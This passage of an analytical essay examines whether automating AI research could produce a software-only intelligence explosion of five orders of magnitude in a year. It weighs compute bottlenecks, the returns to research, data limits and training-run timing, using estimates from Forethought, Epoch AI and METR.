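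Over long periods, whole economies also behave roughly as Cobb-Douglas predicts. Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson argues that automated researchers who think very fast might make that adjustment in days or weeks. In principle, enough of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so thinking could fully replace experiment compute, though this would never be economical.

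He also answers the version of the objection that concerns near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against perfect complements. It is less persuasive against weaker complementarity, because labs' staff and total compute grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

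Davidson gives more weight to the maximum speeds. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up software progress more than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the maximum is below thirtyfold. Such researchers could shrink experiments, stop failures early, optimise every piece of software and think of better ideas, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. But the size of the maximum is what is in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe it is low.

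The interviews aren't enough to tell whether a fixed supply of chips caps the speed-up. The five researchers' average answer for a 900-fold increase in labour implied that software would improve about nine times faster. For the same increase, the CES formula with ρ = −0.2 and no duplicated work gives 10 times, and Forethought's Cobb-Douglas equation with duplicated work gives 8. The two differ widely only at much larger workforces. For a millionfold increase, the CES formula gives 24 times and the Cobb-Douglas equation gives 63.

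*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute. The normal company has 10 million H100s. The automated one has only 200,000, but it has 50 times as much time and 50 times as many staff, all of them world-class. The paper's best guess is that the automated company makes about 20 times as much progress as the normal one. Part of the argument is that a slow company, with 500 million chips and very little time to think, would make at most a tenth as much progress as the normal company, so the automated company should make at least ten times as much. That doesn't follow if labour and compute are complements, because a lab then loses more from a cut in thinking time than it gains from an increase by the same factor.

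There are several ways to improve AI and only one has to work, a point Davidson ranks as roughly the most important. Forethought's interviewees mentioned prompting, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model, which need little compute. One said that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by chips. A lab with unlimited labour and few chips would put its effort into these methods, and the limit on large experiments would matter less until those gains ran out.

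Davidson says that where ρ falls between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference early on, while labour is 10 to 1,000 times its present level. This holds for whether an explosion starts, but not for how much progress fits into a year. A thousandfold increase in labour gives 10 times the present pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0. He puts the probability of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least 5 OOMs in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware, which is very nearly Aschenbrenner's claim. So although Davidson rejects the strongest form of the objection, he still thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

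### Why ordinary chip growth doesn't settle it

Labs keep buying chips, but steady growth in chips doesn't make an explosion more likely than these calculations suggest. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of the chips plus that of algorithmic efficiency, and in an explosion this total keeps rising. A stock of chips that multiplies by the same factor each year adds a constant to the total, so it can't cause that rise. OpenAI's chips grow fourfold a year, which adds 0.6 OOMs a year. This is useful but small beside the 5 OOMs that software would have to supply.

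If labour and compute are complements, adding chips also raises the maximum speed of progress. But today's steady pace already depends on a growing supply of chips, because labs need more experiments as improvements get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and proposes a theory in which algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, though the experimental support for it is limited. Growth in the stock of chips could accelerate only if AI sped up chip production, and building factories takes much longer than writing software.

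Methods that help only at large scale make a fixed supply of chips more limiting. Epoch AI considers them a compute bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored. Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might run only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve its estimate of the returns to research, which determine whether software progress can keep accelerating on its own. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent that acceleration.

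### Running short of data

An automated lab might also run out of good data. Forethought found two data shortages that would slow an intelligence explosion, but none that would stop it.

Recent gains in data quality came largely from people. Labs filter human writing and pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. These methods raise the quality of data towards the level of the best humans. To go beyond that level, AI has to use scarce chips to generate better examples than any that exist.

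AI researchers might be worse at using methods they invent than methods they inherited, a problem Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models work well with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, blog posts and pieces of code about it. A newly invented successor would have no such material, and models still learn poorly from a handful of papers.

Forethought argues that neither problem prevents acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. But that delay would cut a tenfold pace to 6.7-fold, so a single year would bring 3.3 OOMs instead of 5. The real delay may be smaller, because data in many areas is already close to the best human level, and it's plausible that progress there hasn't slowed.

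The amount of data is less of a worry, because a lab can use the same data in each experiment.

### Measuring substitution directly

Research published in 2026 has not produced a better estimate of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, co-written by Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on a compute bottleneck as mixed, and say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier training runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI thinking replaces human thinking. It mentions that experiment compute could be a strong complement to both, but leaves that question to future research.

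The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI agents as the labour, which would save money, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably be too imprecise. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 1.41 if ρ is 0 and by 1.40 if ρ is −0.2. No manager could tell those apart, yet a ρ of 0 implies no maximum speed, while a ρ of −0.2 limits the speed-up to a factor of 32. With a hundred times as many researchers, the pace would be multiplied by 10 if ρ is 0 and by 6 if ρ is −0.2. A trial could detect that difference, but it would have to use AI agents, because a lab could not add that many human researchers. Ho and Whitfill also want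 tests of whether methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, but testing this at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

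## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI research labour grows?

A lab with all the chips it wanted would face another limit, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results. One of their cases is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers at the time of their study as in the early 1970s.

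Chips still improved quickly. The 18-fold rise in researchers is about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so each doubling of researchers went with nearly five doublings of transistor counts. The ratio was far lower for the US economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites the four economists' figure of about 0.32 doublings of productivity for each doubling of research, and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. The ratio for AI software could fall anywhere between these cases.

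Aschenbrenner worked with such models as an economist, and in Situational Awareness he accepts the reasoning behind two objections that follow from them. One is that automated researchers would only maintain the current pace of progress, because the remaining ideas would be so much harder to find. The other is that they would produce only a brief burst of progress.

### Could automation do no more than keep up?

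Aschenbrenner argues that automation would add far more research labour than is needed to offset ideas getting harder to find. A leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold in four years while progress stayed on trend, so he expected a lab to need thousands of researchers four years later to stay on it. At that rate, a millionfold rise would be 24 years of growth at once, and even the 1,700-fold rise at the low end of the chip-based estimate would be 13 years' worth. Situational Awareness calls it a "knife-edge" assumption that automation would supply just enough researchers to keep progress at its old pace.

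This comparison leaves out growth in chips, which also helped sustain the trend and would stop in a software-only explosion. Under Forethought's median exponents, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would have to multiply its research labour by 2.6 to 7 each year to stay on trend, depending on how software is measured. Even at sevenfold a year, a millionfold increase in labour would sustain the trend for seven years, and a 1,700-fold increase for nearly four. The objection that research labour can't keep up therefore fails by a wide margin, unless a shortage of chips makes most of the extra researchers useless.

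### When self-driven progress accelerates

The fizzle objection is harder to answer because, as ideas get harder to find, better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates these opposing effects with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

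Suppose each AI researcher produces one paper a month, and a single researcher needs 2 papers to double the workforce. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows down. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, the model reaches infinite progress in month 8, which no real system could do. The pace stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled.

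Jones's equation has the same dividing line. With the chips fixed, the pace of progress depends on research labour L and the level of software S:

pace ∝ L^(λα) × S^(−β)

Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software, so S can take the place of L:

pace ∝ S^(λα) × S^(−β) = S^(λα − β)

The pace rises as software improves if λα is greater than β. The ratio of the two is the returns to software research:

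r = λα / β

Self-driven progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Forecasters can also estimate r from historical data, because it is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research labour doubles. In the toy model, r is 0.63 in the version that slows down and 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

The labour exponent p determines how sharply the pace changes. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. In an example from Forethought with r = 0.7, software first doubles in a month and the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so it improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That example ignores the losses from parallel work, which amounts to setting p to 1. If p is 0.3 and the first doubling still takes a month, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last,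 and software improves about 250-fold in a year, through eight doublings.

At Forethought's median values, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by 3.5%, so the pace would double only after software had doubled about 20 times. If r is slightly above or below 1, progress therefore speeds up or slows down gradually, without a sudden explosion or stop.

### The essay's own estimate

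Situational Awareness estimates r from two rough figures. At 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, algorithmic efficiency rises 100-fold in four years. Over a similar period, the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab grew about tenfold, from tens to hundreds. Two OOMs of progress for one OOM of staff gives an r of 2. Software that is 100 times better would then supply 100 times the research labour, while the next 100-fold improvement would need only ten times the labour, so progress would sustain itself.

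r is defined in terms of cumulative research effort, but Aschenbrenner uses current headcount. The two grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. Suppose a lab spent one year at its starting size and then grew tenfold in four years. Its cumulative effort would rise 17-fold and r would be 1.6. If it had instead spent four years at its starting size before the same growth, its cumulative effort would rise only fivefold and r would be 2.9.

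Adjusting for staff quality probably raises the estimate of r. Aschenbrenner doubts that a lab's research effort grew as much as tenfold after this adjustment, and if it grew only fivefold, r would be 2.9. Researchers outside the lab also contributed ideas, and their number probably grew more slowly than the lab's staff, which would raise r further.

The growth in chips has a larger effect in the other direction. A lab that gets more chips each year can run more experiments, so some of its past progress belongs to the chips, and in a software-only explosion that help stops. When software has improved at a steady rate, the equation gives

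r = α·g_S / (α·g_L + (1 − α)·g_C)

where g_S, g_L and g_C are the growth of software, staff and experiment compute over the same period, in OOMs. Suppose experiment compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's stock of chips has done recently, which comes to 2.4 OOMs in four years. With equal weights for staff and chips:

r = (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4) ≈ 0.6

At equal weights, r exceeds 1 only if software improved by more than the growth in staff multiplied by the growth in chips. Staff grew 10-fold and chips 256-fold, a product of 2,560, while software improved only 100-fold. But if software had improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, the four-year gain would be 10,000-fold and r would be about 1.2. The essay's conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if software progress was much faster than the essay assumes.

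### Estimates from other kinds of software

Aschenbrenner also cites work by Epoch AI as finding that the returns favour explosive growth. Epoch AI is more cautious in its own summary, saying that the returns may be high enough but that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could drive such growth.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is only about one standard error below 1.

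For each of four other fields, Epoch AI had only one number for progress, an average growth rate over several years, and it measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Its median estimates for all four are above 1. The table includes these estimates, as listed by Forethought, and some rougher ones that Forethought made or cited.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r |
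|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total research effort | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | Authors of papers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and computing degrees | 4 |
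| AI chips (GPUs), 2006–2022 | Research spending | 5 |

Computer vision is the field closest to modern AI, and the 90% interval for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate covers only the compute needed for training, but the feedback loop also depends on how many AI researchers a chip can run. The reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn, which is even further from the quantity in the equation. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, although chess programs are not much like language models.

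None of the software estimates in the table excludes the contribution of faster computers. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Forethought put the current value of r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, counting gains in ability, fine-tuning and tools. It lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

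### How Forethought gets to 1.2

In its simulation paper, Forethought makes these adjustments one at a time, starting from the computer-vision estimate.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, tools and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
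| Cut by a quarter | Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer pick the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Software gets closer to its limits before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The doubling for capability is based on two kinds of evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought chose 2. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

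The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of the doubling time for efficiency in image recognition, 9 months by Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical method and 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's method. Forethought attributes the whole difference to the growing scale of hardware, though the two methods also differ in other ways. The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero over 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, and that software improves by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030.

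Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and it estimates a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. As a check, it counted only savings in running costs, not gains in capability. This gave an r of roughly 1 to 2, so the case for r above 1 doesn't depend entirely on the speculative conversion of capability gains into an equivalent number of researchers. But the check doesn't include Forethought's later reductions to r for fixed hardware.

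### How much credit chips deserve

Ho and Whitfill argue that earlier estimates of r rely too heavily on poor data. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision, and counting a lab's own staff and chips misses academic research. Using the paper count, they estimate that r for language models is clearly above 1. When they instead use OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025, and adjust for the effect of a fixed stock of chips, their estimate falls well below 1.

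One estimate uses annual growth of 3.7-fold in spending on compute, 2.3-fold in staff and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. It gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research input, in line with its share of research spending, and labour one-third. Software then doubles about 0.96 times for each doubling of the combined input. In a software explosion only labour can grow, so r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of labour, is about 0.3.

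The result is very sensitive to the pace of software progress and the weight on labour. The table varies both and keeps the original growth rates for staff and compute.

| Software progress per year | All the weight on labour | Half on labour | A third on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5× | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

For r to pass 1, software must improve more than about 8.6-fold a year if labour has half the weight, and 31-fold if it has a third. Optimists and sceptics about r disagree mostly over how much to reduce it for limited chips. Forethought's chain of adjustments brings r to 4, then cuts it by a quarter because experiment compute would stop growing. If Forethought cut it by two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, and kept its other steps, the final r would be about 0.5.

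Forethought made the smaller cut because the most valuable experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs, and the number of those has not grown with the stock of chips. If so, the growth in chips explains little of past progress, and the labour-only column is the right one. But when Whitfill and Wu made the same assumption about experiments, they found that researchers and compute could hardly replace each other. The assumption that raises r therefore also restores the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

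Ho and Whitfill also question the equation itself. Economists wrote it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the inputs many times in a short period. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI, though even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. Smarter researchers might raise r a great deal. But if progress is measured by intelligence instead of effective compute, r would be lower, because intelligence has probably grown much more slowly.

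In its later review, Epoch AI considers two corrections. Raising the rate of software progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles r, if the inputs stay the same. But much of the measured progress may depend on growth in training compute, and accounting for that lowers r again. After the review, the reviewer thought an explosion less likely than before, and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

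### A contest with fixed hardware

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model in the shortest time on the same eight H100 chips, so growth in the hardware for the final run can't explain their progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR had an AI model estimate the hours of human work behind every record, raised those estimates to match the contributors' recollections, and arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

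This cost stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That implies β was close to zero, meaning new ideas were getting little or no harder to find. If β were zero, r would have no upper limit. METR found the steady cost surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The contributors told METR that better tools and intuition had roughly offset having fewer ideas left to try.

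Over the contest's whole history, the labour cost of each 1% speed-up did rise, from about $200 before the 19th record to about $2,500 afterwards. The early contestants could borrow from published research. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from and found that imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total 31-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0 and original ideas 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. By the AI judge's estimates, an original idea took about eight times as much work per 1% speed-up as an imported one.

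Because contestants borrow from outside research, r is very hard to estimate from the contest. By METR's figures, contestants had put in about 330 hours by the 19th record and 1,650 by April 2026. Cumulative effort rose fivefold while training became 2.3 times as fast, which gives an r of about 0.5. But if the outside research behind the early records was worth ten times the contestants' own hours, cumulative effort rose only 1.4-fold and r is about 2.5.

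The contest's conditions are also far from those in a leading lab. The model has 124 million parameters, the training text is fixed, and the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Most of the lab researchers Forethought interviewed would not say that about their own work.

METR also tested AI agents on the same contest and found that the newer agents' returns diminished quickly. Each doubling of their budget gave about the same gain in speed, while human progress had stayed roughly proportional to the hours worked. After spending up to $10,000, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for the same money. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

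METR suggests the pattern arises because agents can find only some kinds of improvement and soon use them up. If this is still true of the first automated researchers, new ideas will become harder to find more quickly for them than they did for people, and estimates of r based on human history will be too high. More capable models would ease the problem by finding improvements that earlier models missed.

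### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have already learned most of what they can from existing records and would now learn more from experiments. One such experiment would measure how much of software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han's comparison of datasets and training recipes has since begun to measure this with small models.

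Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would help determine the weight on labour. In the first row of the table above, r ranges from 0.3 to 1.3 depending on that weight. They also suggest checking whether important advances come mostly from the labs with the most compute or from the same few people. Anyone could begin this check using published work.

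An experiment with AI agents could measure r more directly. A lab could fix the hardware, let the agents improve the software, and record how much agent time each further doubling of efficiency took. METR expects that agents will eventually keep up with people at large budgets, and that evaluators could then summarise agents' work as the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1% rise in spending. The agents would need problems they had not been trained on, because when METR started agents from an older record in the contest, some of them applied later contestants' improvements from memory.

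### Would a single large jump be enough?

Aschenbrenner's second defence doesn't need r to be above 1. In Situational Awareness, he compares automation to a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of its income. The country would grow much faster for decades, then return to its old rate because ideas would keep getting harder to find. He thinks the jump from hundreds of researchers to a hundred million could similarly bring many OOMs of algorithmic progress.

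The equation shows how far such a jump goes. Suppose automation raises the pace once and the workforce then stays the same size, with no feedback from better software. If g is the boosted growth rate at the start, then

S'/S = g · S^(−β)

and solving this for the level of software after t years gives

S^β = 1 + β·g·t

The essay's 0.5 OOMs a year is a continuous growth rate of 1.15, so ten times that pace means g = 11.5. With β = 0.25, one year gives S^0.25 = 1 + 0.25 × 11.5 = 3.9. Raising that to the fourth power gives a 226-fold improvement, or 2.4 OOMs. To reach the essay's 5 OOMs, the starting pace would need to be 58 times 0.5 OOMs a year. The table shows the gain in one year for several starting speeds and the number of researchers each would need at p = 0.3.

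| Starting pace | Extra researchers needed | OOMs if ideas get no harder (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 100× | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 2,150× | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 32× | 100,000× | 16 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 63× | 1 million× | 32 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Forethought's median β is 0.25, but the column for 0.5 is probably the fairer comparison with Aschenbrenner's essay. Forethought measures software by the research labour it supplies, and counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour. Aschenbrenner counts OOMs of training efficiency, and in those units Forethought's 0.25 becomes 0.5. At that value, a millionfold rise in labour yields about 3 OOMs from the jump alone, or six years of progress at the old rate, and the 1,700-fold rise yields about 1.6 OOMs.

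So the jump alone would bring several years of progress in one, but it would bring a full decade only if the workforce really is about a million times larger and the difficulty of finding ideas grows slowly. Otherwise, reaching a decade requires better software to keep adding researchers during the year. At r = 1, the added researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty, so progress that starts at ten times the normal pace stays there, and the year brings the essay's 5 OOMs. From the same start, the year brings between 2 and 3 OOMs at r = 0.7 and about 1 to 1.5 OOMs at Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.3.

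## Is there room for five more orders of magnitude, and time to train on them?

Software can't improve forever, but the equation for software progress has no upper limit, so it can produce 5 OOMs in a year whether or not methods that efficient can exist. Situational Awareness accepts that there is probably a cap and gives 25 OOMs as an example of a gain that looks impossible, since it would let a lab train a model as good as GPT-4 in fewer than about ten operations.

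Aschenbrenner thinks 5 OOMs are well within reach, because they would take only one more decade of progress at the trend rate. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the last decade's 5 OOMs come from extending a fitted trend. The largest single-task gain Forethought could find in Epoch AI's data is about 2 OOMs, a thousand times smaller than 5 OOMs. It was a hundredfold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

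He also argues that today's methods are crude. Models reason by writing out their thoughts in words, and he expects that a system reasoning in its internal states would be far more efficient. Llama 3, a Meta model, uses as much compute to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a complicated question. Labs have since made some of these gains with reasoning models, which write more before answering a hard question, though each token still takes about the same compute. Epoch AI's reviewer of the evidence on software progress is less hopeful. He suspects that large gains at fixed training compute are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he can't rule them out.

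Aschenbrenner's remaining argument comes from biology. People differ widely in intelligence although their brains share nearly the same design, and a person learns from a tiny fraction of the data that an AI model needs. He infers that the brain needs a tiny fraction of the compute too. That doesn't follow from the data alone, because the brain does a lot of computation on each piece of data it takes in, so its compute has to be estimated separately.

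### Measuring the gap to the brain

Forethought assumes that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought also assumes that a lab will use 10^28 operations to train the first AI that fully automates AI research, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest lab could use by 2030. If an operation on a chip is as useful for research as one in a brain, the AI's training is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's learning. Forethought widens this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

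For convenience, Forethought assumes that the two kinds of operation are equally useful, because this fits its definition of full automation. A lab that can do 10^28 operations in about three months does 10^21 a second, enough to run a million brains. With 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 brains per researcher, or roughly 30 copies at 30 times human speed. The gap also depends on the size of the training run, so a lab that reached full automation with 10^27 operations would have 1 OOM less room. The figure for human learning leaves out evolution's long search for the brain's design, and automated researchers would have to do a search of their own.

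Human learning is not the limit either. Forethought lists seven ways in which AI training could become more efficient than it:

| Source of further gain | Size | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10× to 100,000× | 1 to 5 | Calculation from scaling laws |
| Little of a person's experience bears on the job | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Count of study hours |
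| Better data than people learn from | 3× to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Combining the best human genetic variants | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3× to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Copies that exchange internal signals, not words | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
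| All seven multiplied | | 4 to 14 | |

The first row matters most. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, an efficiently trained model uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years at one a second. If the same laws held for brains, a smaller network with more data could match a person while using 4.5 OOMs less compute. But the laws describe models that predict text, and a brain may follow different ones. Counting one data point a second also ignores how much detail a person sees and hears in that second.

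The IQ row assumes that doubling the compute in a person's learning adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points corresponds to roughly ten times the compute. The brain's physical constraints include signals that travel slowly across it and learning rules in which each connection responds only to its neighbours. Chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and Forethought says it is hard to know how large the net gain would be.

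To Forethought, 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) seemed extremely high, and it suspected that some rows count the same gain twice, so it cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs, or 12 to 32 years of algorithmic progress at the essay's rate of 0.5 OOMs a year.

A commenter on the paper asked why better data should be worth a factor of at most 300, and not 3,000 or 3 million, and found no argument for the range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Tom Davidson, a co-author, replied that the reasoning is visible for three of the factors (too little data, irrelevant experience and human variation). For others, he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess. He conceded that those numbers are particularly untrustworthy and added a warning to the paper that some factors could exceed its upper estimates.

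The guesses matter less for the essay's claim than for Forethought's total. The four rows marked as guesses supply 2 of the 4 OOMs at the low end and 7 of the 14 at the high end. Without them, the other three rows would still leave 2 to 7 OOMs beyond human learning, and 4 to 13 in all. Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs would be within that total range, near the bottom. Without the scaling-law calculation as well, the total would be about 3 to 8 OOMs.

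Forethought's companion note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), gives about 12 OOMs, but it adds little independent support because it assumes a larger training run of 10^29 operations and reuses the same 4 to 10 OOMs. Forethought later raised a more telling doubt in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). People show that learning from little data is possible, but it's unclear how much better language models have become at it, and Forethought is unsure whether models trained from scratch would learn from as little data as people do, even after an intelligence explosion.

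### More ability, or the same ability for less

A lab can use a more efficient method in two ways. It can train an equally capable model with less compute, a downward gain, or train a more capable model with the same compute, an upward gain. The term "effective compute" implies that the two are equivalent. Epoch AI explains that this amounts to assuming a better method shifts the whole line on a graph of ability against training compute sideways, without changing its slope.

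An intelligence explosion needs algorithms that produce more capable models with the same compute, but most of the evidence is about matching existing capabilities with less compute. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, and the 2-OOM record is for matching GPT-2. The comparison with the brain also looks at how much compute is needed for the same level of ability.

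Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs is for upward gains, and it thinks the downward limit could be much closer. Sixteen OOMs downward from 10^28 operations would mean training an expert researcher with 10^12, which by Forethought's figures is a thousandth of a second of brain activity. Five OOMs downward would mean 10^23 operations, or about three years of brain activity, a tenth of what a person has had by age 30. Learning that efficiently would be remarkable, but nothing obviously rules it out.

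Five orders of magnitude of upward progress means that a training run of 10^28 operations produces a model that old methods would have needed 10^33 operations to produce. Nobody can check this by running the old methods, so the claim relies on scaling laws holding far beyond any model anyone has trained.

Distillation can improve smaller models, but it doesn't carry a lab past the best model it could otherwise train. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers also can't count on gains that grow with scale, such as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. They have to find methods that help at the scale they already have.

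### A surge that stops short of the limit

Software progress could stall long before it reached any physical limit. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a lack of experiments would probably stop a surge driven by software alone first. If research effort were the only input, they would put the odds of a self-sustaining surge at about even. They think it more plausible that progress needs both research effort and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other.

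Erdil and Barnett's best evidence specific to AI is that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each at about 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though AI companies were also hiring quickly over the same period. They add that researchers have automated much of their programming over the decades, through specialised libraries and more recently AI tools, without a dramatic speed-up in science.

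Erdil and Barnett estimate the size of the surge using the elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, they say, the surge would end before efficiency had improved by 1 OOM. The sixfold maximum speed that Davidson disputes rests on the same factory estimate, so this is not a second piece of evidence against the essay. Erdil and Barnett themselves call the evidence low in quality and can't rule out that AI research is an exception.

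"Fizzle out" also means that progress stops accelerating, though it could still be fast. At six times the old pace, with ideas getting no harder to find, algorithms would gain 3 OOMs a year and reach 5 in 20 months. It would take longer if ideas did get harder to find. Their argument therefore weakens the essay's one-year deadline more than the idea that another 5 OOMs will eventually come.

### Fitting training runs into a year

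New methods make an AI more capable only once a lab has trained a model with them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading training run takes about three months, so a lab could complete at most four in a row in a year.

Situational Awareness offers two ways round this. One is for a lab to do only a handful of runs, with a bigger jump in each. Four runs would need to gain 1.25 OOMs each, and two would need 2.5 each, about half the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner finds this likely but "kind of scary", because models would improve in sudden leaps. The lab would also have to combine many methods tested only at small scale in one large run and trust them to work together.

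Developers could instead use 1 of the 5 OOMs to shorten training. A method ten times as efficient can train an equally good model in nine days instead of 90. Suppose research proceeds steadily at ten times the old pace, so algorithms improve by 5 OOMs over the year. The table shows what the last model to finish training within the year would gain.

| OOMs spent on speed | Length of the run | OOMs found when the last run starts | OOMs left for the model |
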